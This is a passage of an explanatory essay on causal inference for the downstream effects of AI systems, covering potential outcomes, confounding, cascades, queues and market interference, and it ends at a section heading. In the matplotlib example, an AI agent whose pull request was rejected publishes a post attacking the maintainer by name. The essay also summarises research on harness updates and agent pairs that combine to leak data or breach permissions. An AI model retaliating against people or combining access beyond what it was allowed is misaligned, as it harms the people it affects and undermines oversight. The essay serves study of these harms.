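# Causal inference for the downstream consequences of AI systems' actions

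## What is a downstream consequence, and what does a model evaluation measure?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. It estimates how much an outcome would have differed under another condition, when only one condition occurred. Medical researchers use it to judge drugs, and economists use it to judge policies. AI researchers use it to find out what an AI system's action changes in other firms, public bodies and shared infrastructure.

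A *downstream consequence* is a change in the world, beyond the immediate output or task result, that would not have happened if the AI system had acted differently or if nobody had used it. Most AI testing measures something narrower. A *model-level evaluation* scores a model's outputs or behaviour on set tasks, without observing what others do as a result.

### A code change and its reviewer

Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) describes how outsiders contribute on GitHub. A contributor submits a proposed change, called a pull request. A maintainer, who has the right to alter the project's code, reads it and either merges it or turns it down. Suppose a developer at a company asks an AI assistant to fix a bug in a library that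 volunteers elsewhere maintain. The assistant writes the change and the developer submits it, which gives a volunteer in another organisation a pull request to review.

A model-level evaluation of the assistant ends before the volunteer gets involved. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding ability released in August 2024, consists of 500 real problems from past open-source work. As the research group Epoch AI explains, the model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch should make one set of tests pass that failed before, without breaking a second set that already passed. The score is the share of problems for which the patch meets both conditions.

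METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such scores with the judgement of real maintainers. It paid four maintainers from three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written patches much as they would in ordinary work, without telling them where each patch came from. They would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some failed to fix the bug. Maintainers' judgements are not perfectly consistent. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged, and METR scaled its results to that baseline. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had one attempt, with no chance to revise after comments, so the result helps readers interpret scores but does not show the limit of what models can do. OpenAI, which first published the benchmark, called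 it "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training.

METR's study is still a model-level evaluation, even with human judges. The verdicts were hypothetical, the reviewers were paid to work on a private copy of the code, and no patch reached a project or its users. Downstream consequences are what happens after a patch is submitted to a real project. A volunteer may spend an evening on the patch instead of a security fix. The project may gain a repair or lose a maintainer who quits in frustration, and the people who rely on the library will eventually notice either one.

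Whether code works is a poor guide to how much effort it takes to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and distinguished correctness from *reviewability*, the extent to which a change comes with enough context, evidence and accountable human involvement for a reviewer to spend effort on it productively. An incomplete change whose author explains its aim and their doubts about it may be easier to review than a correct change that nobody has explained. AI tools reduce the effort needed to produce patches, but reviewers have no more attention to give than before.

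### Four objects of evaluation

An evaluator can examine the model, the system built around it, the people using it, or the organisations and infrastructure it affects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) distinguishes the first two by defining a model as a set of components considered apart from any deployment, and a system as a model inside an application. In the example, the system includes the assistant's instructions, its filters and its permission to open pull requests. The user is the developer, who may or may not read the patch before sending it. The organisations and infrastructure are the volunteer project and every product that contains its library.

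Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide much the same ground into three layers: capability (of both model and system), human interaction, and systemic impact. They regard capability tests as an early indicator of harm that cannot establish whether harm follows, because that depends on who uses the system and where. For example, the same model's habit of writing long-winded patches is a nuisance in a company with paid reviewers and may be a serious burden on a project with one volunteer. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in use, calls a model's immediate outputs its primary effects and reserves "secondary and tertiary effects" for changes such as a shift in workflow or in who makes decisions.

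Measurements of one object are seldom linked to measurements of another. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures used in AI ethics, found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of a single component to a later harm to users. An organisation can also misread its own figures. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, warn that AI may "merely shift burdens to new parts of the workflow". In the example, the developer's company would record a bug fixed in minutes, but nobody would record the time the volunteer spent that evening.

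Counting downstream events is a start, but measuring an AI system's effect also requires knowing what would have happened without it. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "AI slop", meaning low-value generated work. They found 1,786 in 76 projects, and two of those projects accounted for over 40%. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026. However, some of the contributors might have sent poor handwritten patches if they had had no AI tool, and some maintainers may have begun to label pull requests they used to close without comment.

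### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write this down with *potential outcomes*. A potential outcome is the outcome a unit would have under one specified condition, whether or not that condition occurred. Let the unit be one software project over six months, and let the outcome be the hours per week that its maintainers spend on review. Y(1) stands for the hours if the project receives AI-written changes, and Y(0) for the hours if it does not. The causal effect on that project is

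Y(1) − Y(0).

The project either receives such changes during those six months or it does not, so we can observe only one of the two numbers. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. More data on the same project cannot supply the missing number, because the events that would have produced it never happened.

There are two ways around the problem, and both rest on assumptions. The first is to treat two occasions as interchangeable. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off in effect observes both outcomes, provided that the lamp was not flickering by itself and the first flick left no trace. A model is much like the lamp because an evaluator can restore the same starting state and run it again, but a volunteer who reads a second patch for a bug already knows the bug. METR faced this difficulty when its maintainers reviewed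 patches from several models for the same problem. It found no sign that their verdicts grew harsher or milder in later rounds, which supports the assumption for verdicts but leaves open whether it holds for their time or patience.

The other way is to give up on the single project and estimate an average over many. Writing E for the average over a population, the average effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

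The right-hand side matters because different projects can supply its two terms. Some reveal Y(1) and others reveal Y(0).

### Compared with what?

Y(0) has so far meant "no AI-written changes", which leaves open what happens instead. Holland writes that the effect of a cause "is always relative to another cause", so the effect of an AI system's action is undefined until someone specifies the alternative.

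It can be correct to say that the AI-written patch adds to the volunteer's work or that it reduces it, depending on the alternative. Suppose the volunteer spends 40 minutes reviewing it. If nobody would have submitted anything otherwise, the patch has added 40 minutes to her week. If an older model would have written a messier patch that took an hour to review, the newer model has saved her 20 minutes. If a newcomer would have written the patch by hand, asking questions along the way and taking up 90 minutes of her time, the AI-written patch has saved her 50.

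The consequences attributed to an AI system's action can depend heavily on what the action is compared with. In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, describes rejecting the change in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The project had set the task aside for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer describing and measuring it than the fix itself would have taken. If Shambaugh would otherwise have written the code, the agent could have saved very little labour, but if a beginner would have written it, the agent would have taken away the chance to learn that the task was meant to provide.

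Without a predictive model, a public agency would usually still make decisions some other way, such as by applying fixed priority rules or leaving the matter to a judge's discretion. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for this alternative. The model's error rate does not measure whether it improves on that alternative.

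### The estimand, confounding and randomisation

Once the comparison is fixed, a study can state its *estimand*, the causal quantity it aims to estimate, specifying the units, comparison, outcome and time period. *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (2023) recommends imagining the ideal experiment and writing down its parts. In the example, the estimand might be the difference in average weekly review hours, over six months, between accepting and refusing AI-written changes, among active, volunteer-run open-source projects. Measuring bugs that reach users instead of review hours, or covering three years instead of six months, would give a different estimand, possibly with the opposite sign.

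The obvious way to estimate it is to compare projects that receive AI-written changes with projects that do not. The table shows invented weekly review hours for four projects, including both potential outcomes for each project, which no real study could observe together.

| Project | Y(0), without AI-written changes | Y(1), with AI-written changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (popular) | 20 | 24 | 4 |
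| B (popular) | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| C (obscure) | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| D (obscure) | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The true average effect is 3 hours. Popular projects attract more contributors of every kind, so suppose that the popular projects, A and B, receive AI-written changes while C and D do not. An analyst then sees 24 hours in the first group and 4 in the second, a difference of 20. Of those 20 hours, 4 are the effect on A and B, and the other 16 would have separated the two pairs anyway. This is *confounding*, in which a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, here popularity, makes them move together even if neither causes the other. Confounding can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. If maintainers of overworked projects banned AI-written changes, the same comparison could make those changes seem to reduce maintainers' work.

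Randomisation removes confounding because a random choice doesn't depend on a project's popularity or anything else about it. There are six ways to pick two of the four projects for AI-written changes. Four of them pair a popular project with an obscure one, and each gives a difference of exactly 3. Picking A and B gives 20, and picking C and D gives −14. The average over all six is 3, the true effect. With four projects, a single draw can still be badly misleading, but with thousands, a lopsided draw is very unlikely and the difference between the groups will be close to the true average effect.

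*The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) names three basic conditions for such an estimate. *Exchangeability* means that the groups would have had the same average outcomes under the same condition, which the lottery ensures. *Positivity* means that every kind of project had some chance of receiving either condition. *Consistency* means that a project's observed outcome is its potential outcome under the condition it received, which becomes doubtful when "AI-written changes" covers both careful work and spam. The notation Y(1) and Y(0) also requires that one project's outcome does not depend on what other projects receive. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption *interference*, and one volunteer who maintains two projects is enough to cause it.

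### A causal diagram

Researchers often draw their assumptions as a *causal diagram*, in which each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects. The simplest one for the example is a chain:

AI output → reviewer's decision → project outcome.

The reviewer's decision is a *mediator*, a variable on the path from cause to outcome. Liu and colleagues describe predictive tools in public services with the same sequence of prediction, human decision and outcome, and they note that even a perfect tool may change nothing if decision-makers ignore it. A model-level evaluation measures only the first step in this sequence.

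The diagram needs two additions to be realistic. One is an arrow directly from the AI output to the project outcome, because reading a patch takes up the volunteer's time whatever she decides. The other is popularity, with one arrow to the amount of AI output a project receives and one to the project's outcome. Popularity causes the confounding in the table, and an analyst can deal with it by comparing projects of similar popularity.

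Holding the mediator fixed in the same way would distort the estimate. An analyst who compared only merged AI-written patches with merged human-written ones might find them equally good for the project, but the comparison would leave out the hours that volunteers spent on patches they rejected. The diagram is mainly useful for showing which variables to hold fixed and which to leave alone, though it cannot show that its arrows are right.

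### Average effects and single events

Everything so far concerns how much AI use changes outcomes on average, but someone who has suffered a loss usually wants to know whether a particular action caused it. Holland distinguishes the effects of causes from the causes of effects and argues that statistics is better suited to measuring the former. We can know an average precisely and still know little about one case. In the table, for example, the average effect is 3 hours, although no single project has an effect of 3 hours.

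The matplotlib case raises the second question more than once. After the rejection, the agent published a post attacking Shambaugh by name, and at first nobody knew whether a person had told it to. A study of a thousand rejected agents might establish how often they retaliate, but not what set off this post. The question also applies to the rejection itself. The project's policy required a human behind each contribution, and the agent did not meet it. But the maintainers later concluded that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so the agent's authorship, though a reason for the rejection, made no difference to whether the project took the code. Because of cases like this, finding an *actual cause*, an event that caused a particular outcome in one particular case, takes more than the subtraction Y(1) − Y(0).

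## Why can tests of a model's outputs miss these effects?

An evaluation of a model's outputs can be accurate and still miss a downstream consequence, because the consequence may depend on the software around the model, how people respond to the outputs, how much other work competes for their attention, or events months later. Most such evaluations hold these factors fixed or leave them out.

### Safe parts in unsafe combinations

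Engineers often check a system one part at a time. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what this misses in an AI agent's *harness*, the software that determines what the model can read, remember and do. Some harnesses now update themselves from experience. Suppose one update adds Bob to a list of authorised users and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory, where authorised users can reach it. Bob can then get into the account, though neither update alone would have let him.

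The researchers ran each pair of updates in four configurations: neither update, each one alone, and both. They could observe all four potential outcomes because they could reset the harness to its starting state. They kept only the pairs for which the first three configurations were safe and neither update made the agent worse at its task. Applying both updates then produced a safety violation in 22 of 157 pairs on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on another and 19 of 1,243 on a third. The benchmarks differ in their tasks and in how the researchers formed the pairs, so none of these rates estimates how often deployed agents fail this way. In 15 of 138 triples on the first benchmark, all three updates together were unsafe even though each update and each pair was safe.

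Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. With three kinds of component and n stored versions of each, there are 3n² + n³ ways to combine versions from at least two kinds. That makes 1,300 combinations when n is 10 and 1,030,000 when n is 100.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) uses a small case to prove that two agents can together gain a forbidden capability that neither has alone. The capability requires two others, and each agent has one of them. For example, if one agent can read customer records and another can send email outside the company, together they can leak the records, but no test of either agent by itself would reveal this. Testing models separately can also miss unfairness. A recommendation system may use one model to fetch candidate items and another to rank them, and even a fair ranking cannot restore items that the first model never fetched. *From Models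 to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2025) therefore assesses what the whole system delivers to each group of users.

Safety engineers knew about such failures long before language models. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out that accidents can happen when no component has failed. They describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough to show that it was safe in the 737 MAX-8. The new aircraft's version differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues regard good benchmark results as necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety.

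A test of the complete system can catch such failures if it happens to exercise the right combination, but often no single organisation has the complete system to test.

### The cascade

Neumann and Singh (2026) introduced the term *cascade* in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* for how effects build up along an AI supply chain as one component's output becomes another's input. These components include safety filters, databases, developers' instructions and users' saved preferences. A component may add information, change how the model behaves, bring in a user's history, remove content or reformat an answer. Later components can amplify, weaken or cancel the effects of earlier ones.

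The main example is a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database retrieves the employee's recent messages about project deadlines and late-night work. An outside service then classifies this as a mental-health crisis, which triggers a crisis plan. A language model receives the plan and writes a therapeutic reply. As a result of mentioning a moment of stress, the employee has a formal report on file at work.

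An evaluation of the language model alone would score its reply to a crisis plan, and that reply might be excellent. But the downstream consequence is the report, which has little to do with the quality of the reply. To find out what caused the report, an investigator could rerun the chain without the retrieved messages, or with a different crisis classifier, and see whether it still ended in a report.

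Neumann and Singh describe two aspects of the cascade. In the *component cascade*, technical effects compound from one part to the next. The *stakeholder cascade* concerns who controls each part. In the example, the employer might run the database, a second company the classifier and a third the language model. The employer may be unable to inspect the classifier, and the classifier's owner may not know that a positive result leads to a report. Even after someone notices the harm, it can be unclear who could have prevented it and who should fix it.

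Auditors of such a chain face several difficulties. One is *non-modularity*, meaning that components together produce effects that nobody can attribute to any single one. Neumann and Singh borrow the comparison of a blended soup, where the fault may lie in the mixture rather than in any ingredient. Another is *opacity*, since each organisation usually sees only the part it manages. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, helps only partly because the filters and instructions around the model can stay hidden. A third is *dynamism*, meaning that the route through the components changes. A negative result from the classifier would have sent the employee's message to different components, and an agent that chooses its own tools may take a new route on every run.

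Tests of the finished application solve only part of this problem, because they may detect that something went wrong without showing which interaction caused it. Neumann and Singh want audits of the cascade to complement model evaluations. Their argument is conceptual, and they have no data on how often cascades cause harm. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that harmful interactions occur, though only inside a single harness. The cascade mainly describes the route from a model to a finished application, and many downstream consequences begin after that.

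### People and competitors adapt

Freelancer.com is an online marketplace where employers post short jobs and workers bid for them with a price and a cover letter. In April 2023 it gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a tool that writes a letter tailored to the job. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analysed more than 5 million letters from before and after the launch, measuring tailoring by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by an estimated 1.31 standard deviations, so the tool would have clearly passed a test of its outputs.

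Employers then paid less attention to tailoring. Its correlation with callbacks, in which an employer contacts a bidder, fell by 52%, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site, rose by 22%. Tailoring predicted callbacks less well even for letters written without the tool, as one would expect when employers cannot tell which letters were written with it. A worker who had always written careful letters by hand could therefore lose an advantage without using AI.

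The evidence that the tool improved letters is stronger than the evidence that it changed employers' behaviour. The estimate for letters comes from comparing workers who had access to the tool with workers who did not. The fall in the correlation comes from comparing the whole market before and after the launch, so it could partly reflect OpenAI's release a month earlier of GPT-4, which can also write cover letters.

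Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or in wages, but totals can stay the same while different people get the jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation is an extreme case, as the observed fall in the value of letters was only partial. A test of individual letters would miss this shift in who gets hired, because every letter in the simulation could be well written.

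Similar feedback occurs when people act on a prediction and thereby change the outcome it was meant to predict.

### A queue of correct requests

AI can also change outcomes simply by increasing the amount of work that reaches a shared resource. Imagine a review desk with one reviewer, who handles one request per hour on average. Requests arrive at an average rate of 0.8 per hour, so the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. The simplest standard model of a queue, known as M/M/1, assumes that requests arrive independently at random, that handling times vary randomly around their average (following an exponential distribution), and that nobody gives up. If λ is the arrival rate and μ the rate at which the reviewer can work, the mean time a request spends at the desk, including its handling, is

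W = 1/(μ − λ).

With μ = 1 and λ = 0.8, the mean time is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 hours. If an AI assistant makes requests easier to write and arrivals rise by a fifth, to 0.96 per hour, the mean time rises to 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 hours. This happens even though every additional request is correct and takes no longer to review than the old ones.

| Requests per hour | Reviewer busy | Mean number at the desk | Mean time at the desk |
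|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 1 | 2 hours |
| 0.80 | 80% | 4 | 5 hours |
| 0.90 | 90% | 9 | 10 hours |
| 0.96 | 96% | 24 | 25 hours |
| 0.99 | 99% | 99 | 100 hours |

An evaluator who checked every AI-written request would find nothing wrong with any of them. But the mean number of requests at the desk has risen by 20, so requests accumulate 20 more hours of delay every hour. Since 0.16 extra requests arrive per hour, each extra request accounts for 125 hours of delay (20 / 0.16). It spends 25 of those hours at the desk and adds the remaining 100 to the delays of other requests. Comparing AI-written with handwritten requests would not reveal the problem either, because both kinds wait in the same queue and take equally long.

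The direction of the effect depends on details that a correctness score does not include. If the assistant also made requests clearer, so that the average review took 50 minutes instead of an hour, the reviewer could handle 1.2 per hour. The mean time would then be 1/(1.2 − 0.96), or about 4.2 hours, which is shorter than before anyone used AI. Real desks also differ from the model, since a manager may hire a second reviewer, applicants may give up, and a tired reviewer may start approving requests unread. The 25 hours is also a long-run average, which a queue this busy takes a long time to reach.

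Employers may already face something similar. Cui and colleagues cite a 2025 report that job applications on LinkedIn rose 45% in one year. The rise is widely attributed to generative AI, but how much of it AI caused can't be determined from that figure alone.

### Effects that arrive after scoring

Any score covers a limited period, so a result can be correct when recorded but misleading later. In the harness example, the bank-account update passes its test as long as Bob is not on the list of authorised users. If someone adds Bob a month later, the same update becomes dangerous.

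Social effects can take longer still. If employers rely more on past work and less on letters, newcomers may struggle to get a first job, and the loss would build up over several years. Cui and colleagues had about five months of data after the launch and caution that their finding on total hiring may not capture the long-term effect. Testing more letters would not have helped, because the employers had not yet reacted.

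### What researchers have measured

*Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 review of measures used in AI ethics, gives some idea of where researchers have concentrated. Its compilers searched two large computing libraries for papers, published between January 2017 and August 2023, that proposed a way to measure whether an AI system follows an ethical principle such as fairness or privacy. They added papers found through citations and experts' suggestions, extracted 791 measures from 257 papers, and recorded which part of the system each measure assesses.

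*Measuring What Matters* reports that 57.3% of the measures assess the model, 42.6% assess its output, and 25.4% assess the interaction between users and outputs. Because a measure can belong to several groups, the first two figures do not mean that nearly every measure stops at the output, even though they add up to almost 100%. Other findings are more relevant to downstream consequences. All the measures of society-wide harm concerned either the loss of information or the environment, and none covered cultural, economic or political effects. None of the papers discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring.

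The review is good evidence of what computing researchers had proposed by 2023, but not of which measures companies use now. Its classification also involved judgement, and a count of measures is not evidence of how much harm they fail to detect.

By 2023 researchers had published frameworks for evaluating more than a model's outputs, including a three-layer scheme by Weidinger and colleagues and a taxonomy by Solaiman and colleagues that separated a model's own properties from its effects on people and society. Later work used the model side of that taxonomy more than the social side. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* used the taxonomy to examine 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources. It covered seven topics, such as bias and energy consumption, that evaluators can often assess without knowing how a model will be used, and left out effects on inequality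 and labour. Even on those seven topics, developers reported little, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining.

Some newer tests of AI's impact on people still score text. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) covers 48,540 conversations with ten models. The models did relatively well on privacy and health information, and poorly on measures of users' learning and agency. Such scores can identify a conversation in which the model does a student's thinking for them, but finding out whether the student knows less at the end of term requires data on students.

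### The case for testing models

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use a model. One example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious page. The email can be ordinary because the malicious content is on the page, which the model never receives. A model that refused to write any such email would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting most defences outside the model, for example in email scanners.

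Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they consider it weaker for accidents and bias. They also accept exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They think *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do harm, can give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, objects to the blanket claim. It argues that some safety measures work best inside the model and others in the system or its surroundings, so developers have to decide case by case.

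Model tests also have practical advantages over studies of downstream consequences. They are inexpensive, and an evaluator can repeat them exactly. Most importantly, evaluators can run them before release, when nobody can yet observe how a market responds to the product. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that large studies with human participants can take months, whereas leading models now advance from week to week. Component tests also help identify which part of a product to fix, whereas a downstream study may show only that the product causes delays.

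A model test can sometimes rule out a hazard. If an attack requires finding an unknown software flaw, and a model cannot find such flaws, the model cannot supply that step. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for this general kind of safety work, which considers whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. It contrasts this with the "downstream" safety that engineers traditionally assess in a particular setting, such as the roads, speed limits and weather a self-driving car will meet.

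A test can rule out a hazard this way only if it drew out the best the model can do and the missing capability cannot come from somewhere else. *Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains* describes how the same model can become more capable when someone gives it more computation for each answer or builds better software around it. A second agent may also supply what the model lacks, as in the example of the leaked records. A negative result is therefore most reliable for a specified system with specified tools. It does not rule out the overloaded review desk, because that hazard requires only ordinary competence and many users.

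### When a model score predicts downstream effects

A model's test score can predict a downstream effect if the relationship between the two is stable. This requires the test to cover the system people will use, with inputs like the ones they will give it. People must also continue to act on outputs much as they did when researchers established the relationship, and a change in volume must not overload anything that users share. To know how large an effect to expect from a given score, researchers also need to have measured the downstream effect for earlier, similar systems over a long enough period.

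*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a way to establish such a relationship for *harmful capability uplift*, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from using a model. Researchers would measure uplift in human trials for several models and fit the equation

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

where U is the uplift, each BM is a benchmark score and each β is the estimated weight of that score. They could then forecast the uplift of a slightly updated model from its scores, and save new trials for spot checks and for forecasts above a set threshold. This is a plan and not yet a tested method. It should work best for small updates, since a very different model may change how people use it and with that the weights.

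A model's test score can be a poor predictor of its performance when the inputs change. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

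The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, participants often left it out of their answers. The models' scores on matching medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with participants' results. Results from simulated patients also correlated only weakly with those of real participants. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the old models had already scored almost perfectly on the direct test, so a higher score on it could not show whether the conversations had improved.

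Evidence from office work is more favorable to model testing. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do tasks typical of their jobs with one of 13 models or with no AI. Each year of progress in the models reduced the time per task by about 8%, so a newer model did predict faster work. Expert graders also gave higher marks to people who had AI, but the marks did not improve with newer models, even though the quality of what the models produced alone kept rising. A forecast based on the models' own output would therefore have wrongly predicted that the quality of people's work would improve with newer models. Merali suggests that users stop once the work seems good enough.

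These conditions made prediction easier. Each participant worked alone on a task of about 26 minutes, a grader marked the work soon afterwards, and no competitor had time to respond. In an ordinary company, a colleague has to read the finished report, and if everyone writes reports faster, that colleague may have the same problem as the reviewer at the desk.

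## How is an effect defined when one firm's use of AI changes another's outcome?

In Merali's experiment with office workers, each participant worked alone, so one participant's use of AI could not change another's result. Statisticians call the assumption that there is no interference of this kind the *stable unit treatment value assumption*.

Organisations that compete, trade or share a resource often break the assumption. If a shop lets software set its prices, the shop across the road may gain or lose customers. At the overloaded review desk, the extra requests from AI users delayed everyone else's. Such effects reach people who use no AI. Interference also occurs without AI. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) mentions an urban renewal programme that draws capital away from neighbouring towns, so the treated town's gain may come partly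 at their expense.

With interference, a firm has more than two potential outcomes. Let z = (z₁, …, z_N) record which of N firms use AI, with zᵢ = 1 if firm i does and 0 if it does not. Firm i's outcome, Yᵢ(z), depends on the whole list. There are 2ᴺ possible lists, so in a market of ten firms each firm has 1,024 potential outcomes, and we observe only one of them.

### Exposure mappings

To estimate an effect from data, researchers have to assume that many different combinations of firms using AI would lead to the same outcome for a given firm. In *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, Hudgens and Halloran (2008) considered infectious diseases, where one person's risk depends on who else has been vaccinated. They assumed *partial interference*, meaning that people affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. For firms, the groups might be local markets.

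Aronow and Samii use a more general device, the *exposure mapping*. This is a rule that sums up everyone's treatments into the condition a given unit experiences. In symbols,

Dᵢ = f(z, θᵢ),

where θᵢ records the relevant facts about firm i, such as which firms it competes with, and Dᵢ is the firm's exposure. A shop with one rival has four possible exposures: neither shop uses AI, only this one does, only the rival does, or both do. A shop with ten rivals might need a coarser rule, such as "own firm and most rivals use AI".

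The mapping is correct if any two lists that give a firm the same exposure also give it the same outcome. Choosing a mapping takes judgement. If f returns only the firm's own treatment, it assumes no interference. If f treats every list as a separate exposure for every firm, no two firms are ever comparable, and Aronow and Samii note that the experiment then can't yield average effects of particular exposures. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) describes a correct mapping as critical to the earlier theory. Even a correct mapping leaves out how a rival's AI affects the firm. It does not distinguish software that cuts the rival's prices from software that improves its deliveries, if both take away the same number of customers.

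When a lottery decides who adopts, researchers can calculate each firm's probability of each exposure. These probabilities can differ between firms even if the lottery treats them all alike. If each firm adopts on the toss of a fair coin, the chance of full adoption is a quarter in a market with two firms and an eighth in a market with three. Firms from three-firm markets will therefore be underrepresented among those with full adoption. Aronow and Samii correct for this by weighting each observed outcome by one over the probability of the firm's exposure, which is a weight of 4 for full adoption in a two-firm market and 8 in a three-firm market. A monopolist can never have the exposure "rival uses AI", so researchers have to leave monopolists out when estimating that exposure's effect.

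### A market with two firms

Suppose two competing firms may each use a pricing algorithm. Y(a, b) is a firm's profit margin when its own treatment is a and its rival's is b. The margins below are invented.

| Own firm uses the algorithm | Rival uses it | Potential outcome | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Y(0, 0) | 10 |
| Yes | No | Y(1, 0) | 10 |
| No | Yes | Y(0, 1) | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | Y(1, 1) | 13 |

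The *direct effect* is the effect of a firm's own treatment with its rival's held fixed, Y(1, b) − Y(0, b). It is 0 if the rival does not use the algorithm and 3 if it does. The *spillover effect* is the effect of the rival's treatment with the firm's own held fixed, Y(a, 1) − Y(a, 0). This is 0 for a firm without the algorithm and 3 for a firm with it. The *total effect* compares everyone being treated with no one being treated:

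Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 13 − 10 = 3.

Hudgens and Halloran use "total effect" more broadly, to compare a treated unit under one rule for allocating treatment with an untreated unit under another. If the rules are "treat everyone" and "treat no one", their definition gives the same 3.

The total effect is the sum of a direct effect and a spillover effect, but the split depends on which firm's adoption we count first. If we count the firm's own adoption first, the direct effect is 0 and the spillover is 3. If we count the rival's first, the spillover is 0 and the direct effect is 3. We can't assign a share of the increase to the firm's own software, because the increase occurs only when both firms adopt.

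If each firm tosses a fair coin to decide whether to adopt, an adopter's rival also adopts half the time, so adopters earn (10 + 13)/2 = 11.5 on average. Non-adopters always earn 10. The difference between the groups is 1.5, half of the total effect, even though adoption is randomised and there is no confounding.

The 1.5 is correct as the average direct effect when the rival has a 50% chance of adopting. If firms adopt with probability p instead, the difference between adopters and non-adopters is 3p. A pilot in which one firm in ten adopts would therefore show a gain of 0.3, far below the gain of 3 when everyone adopts. An experiment that randomised whole markets would show the gain of 3. The comparison between firms leaves out the customers who pay for these higher margins, because nobody assigned them a treatment.

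### Pricing software at German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a real market after German petrol stations began to let software set their prices. Since 2013, stations in Germany have had to report price changes in real time to a public authority, which passes them on to websites and navigation systems so that drivers can find cheap fuel. A station's software can also use the data to track rivals' prices. Trade publications indicate that AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. According to a summary by Clark and Ershov (2023), also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the software learns from past prices, sales and costs, and its developers say most customers let it run without human intervention.

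The data contained prices but no record of who had bought the software, so the researchers looked for *structural breaks*, lasting changes in how a station set its prices. They used four markers: how many times a day the station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker at each station, they tested every week as a possible break and picked the week with the largest F-statistic, which measures how much better two patterns fit the data than one. Because a single break could have many causes, such as a new manager, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two markers broke within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition, and most breaks fell in the summer of 2017.

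Assad and colleagues' draft of January 2021 describes the market in more detail. It covers 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018, with an average margin of 8.3 cents per litre over the wholesale price after tax. One of its three markers is the average size of price changes, which it uses in place of the responses to oil and weather. At stations with a break in the relevant marker, the number of price changes rose from about six to nine a day, and the average time to respond to a rival fell from 64 minutes to 54.

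### Brand headquarters as an instrument

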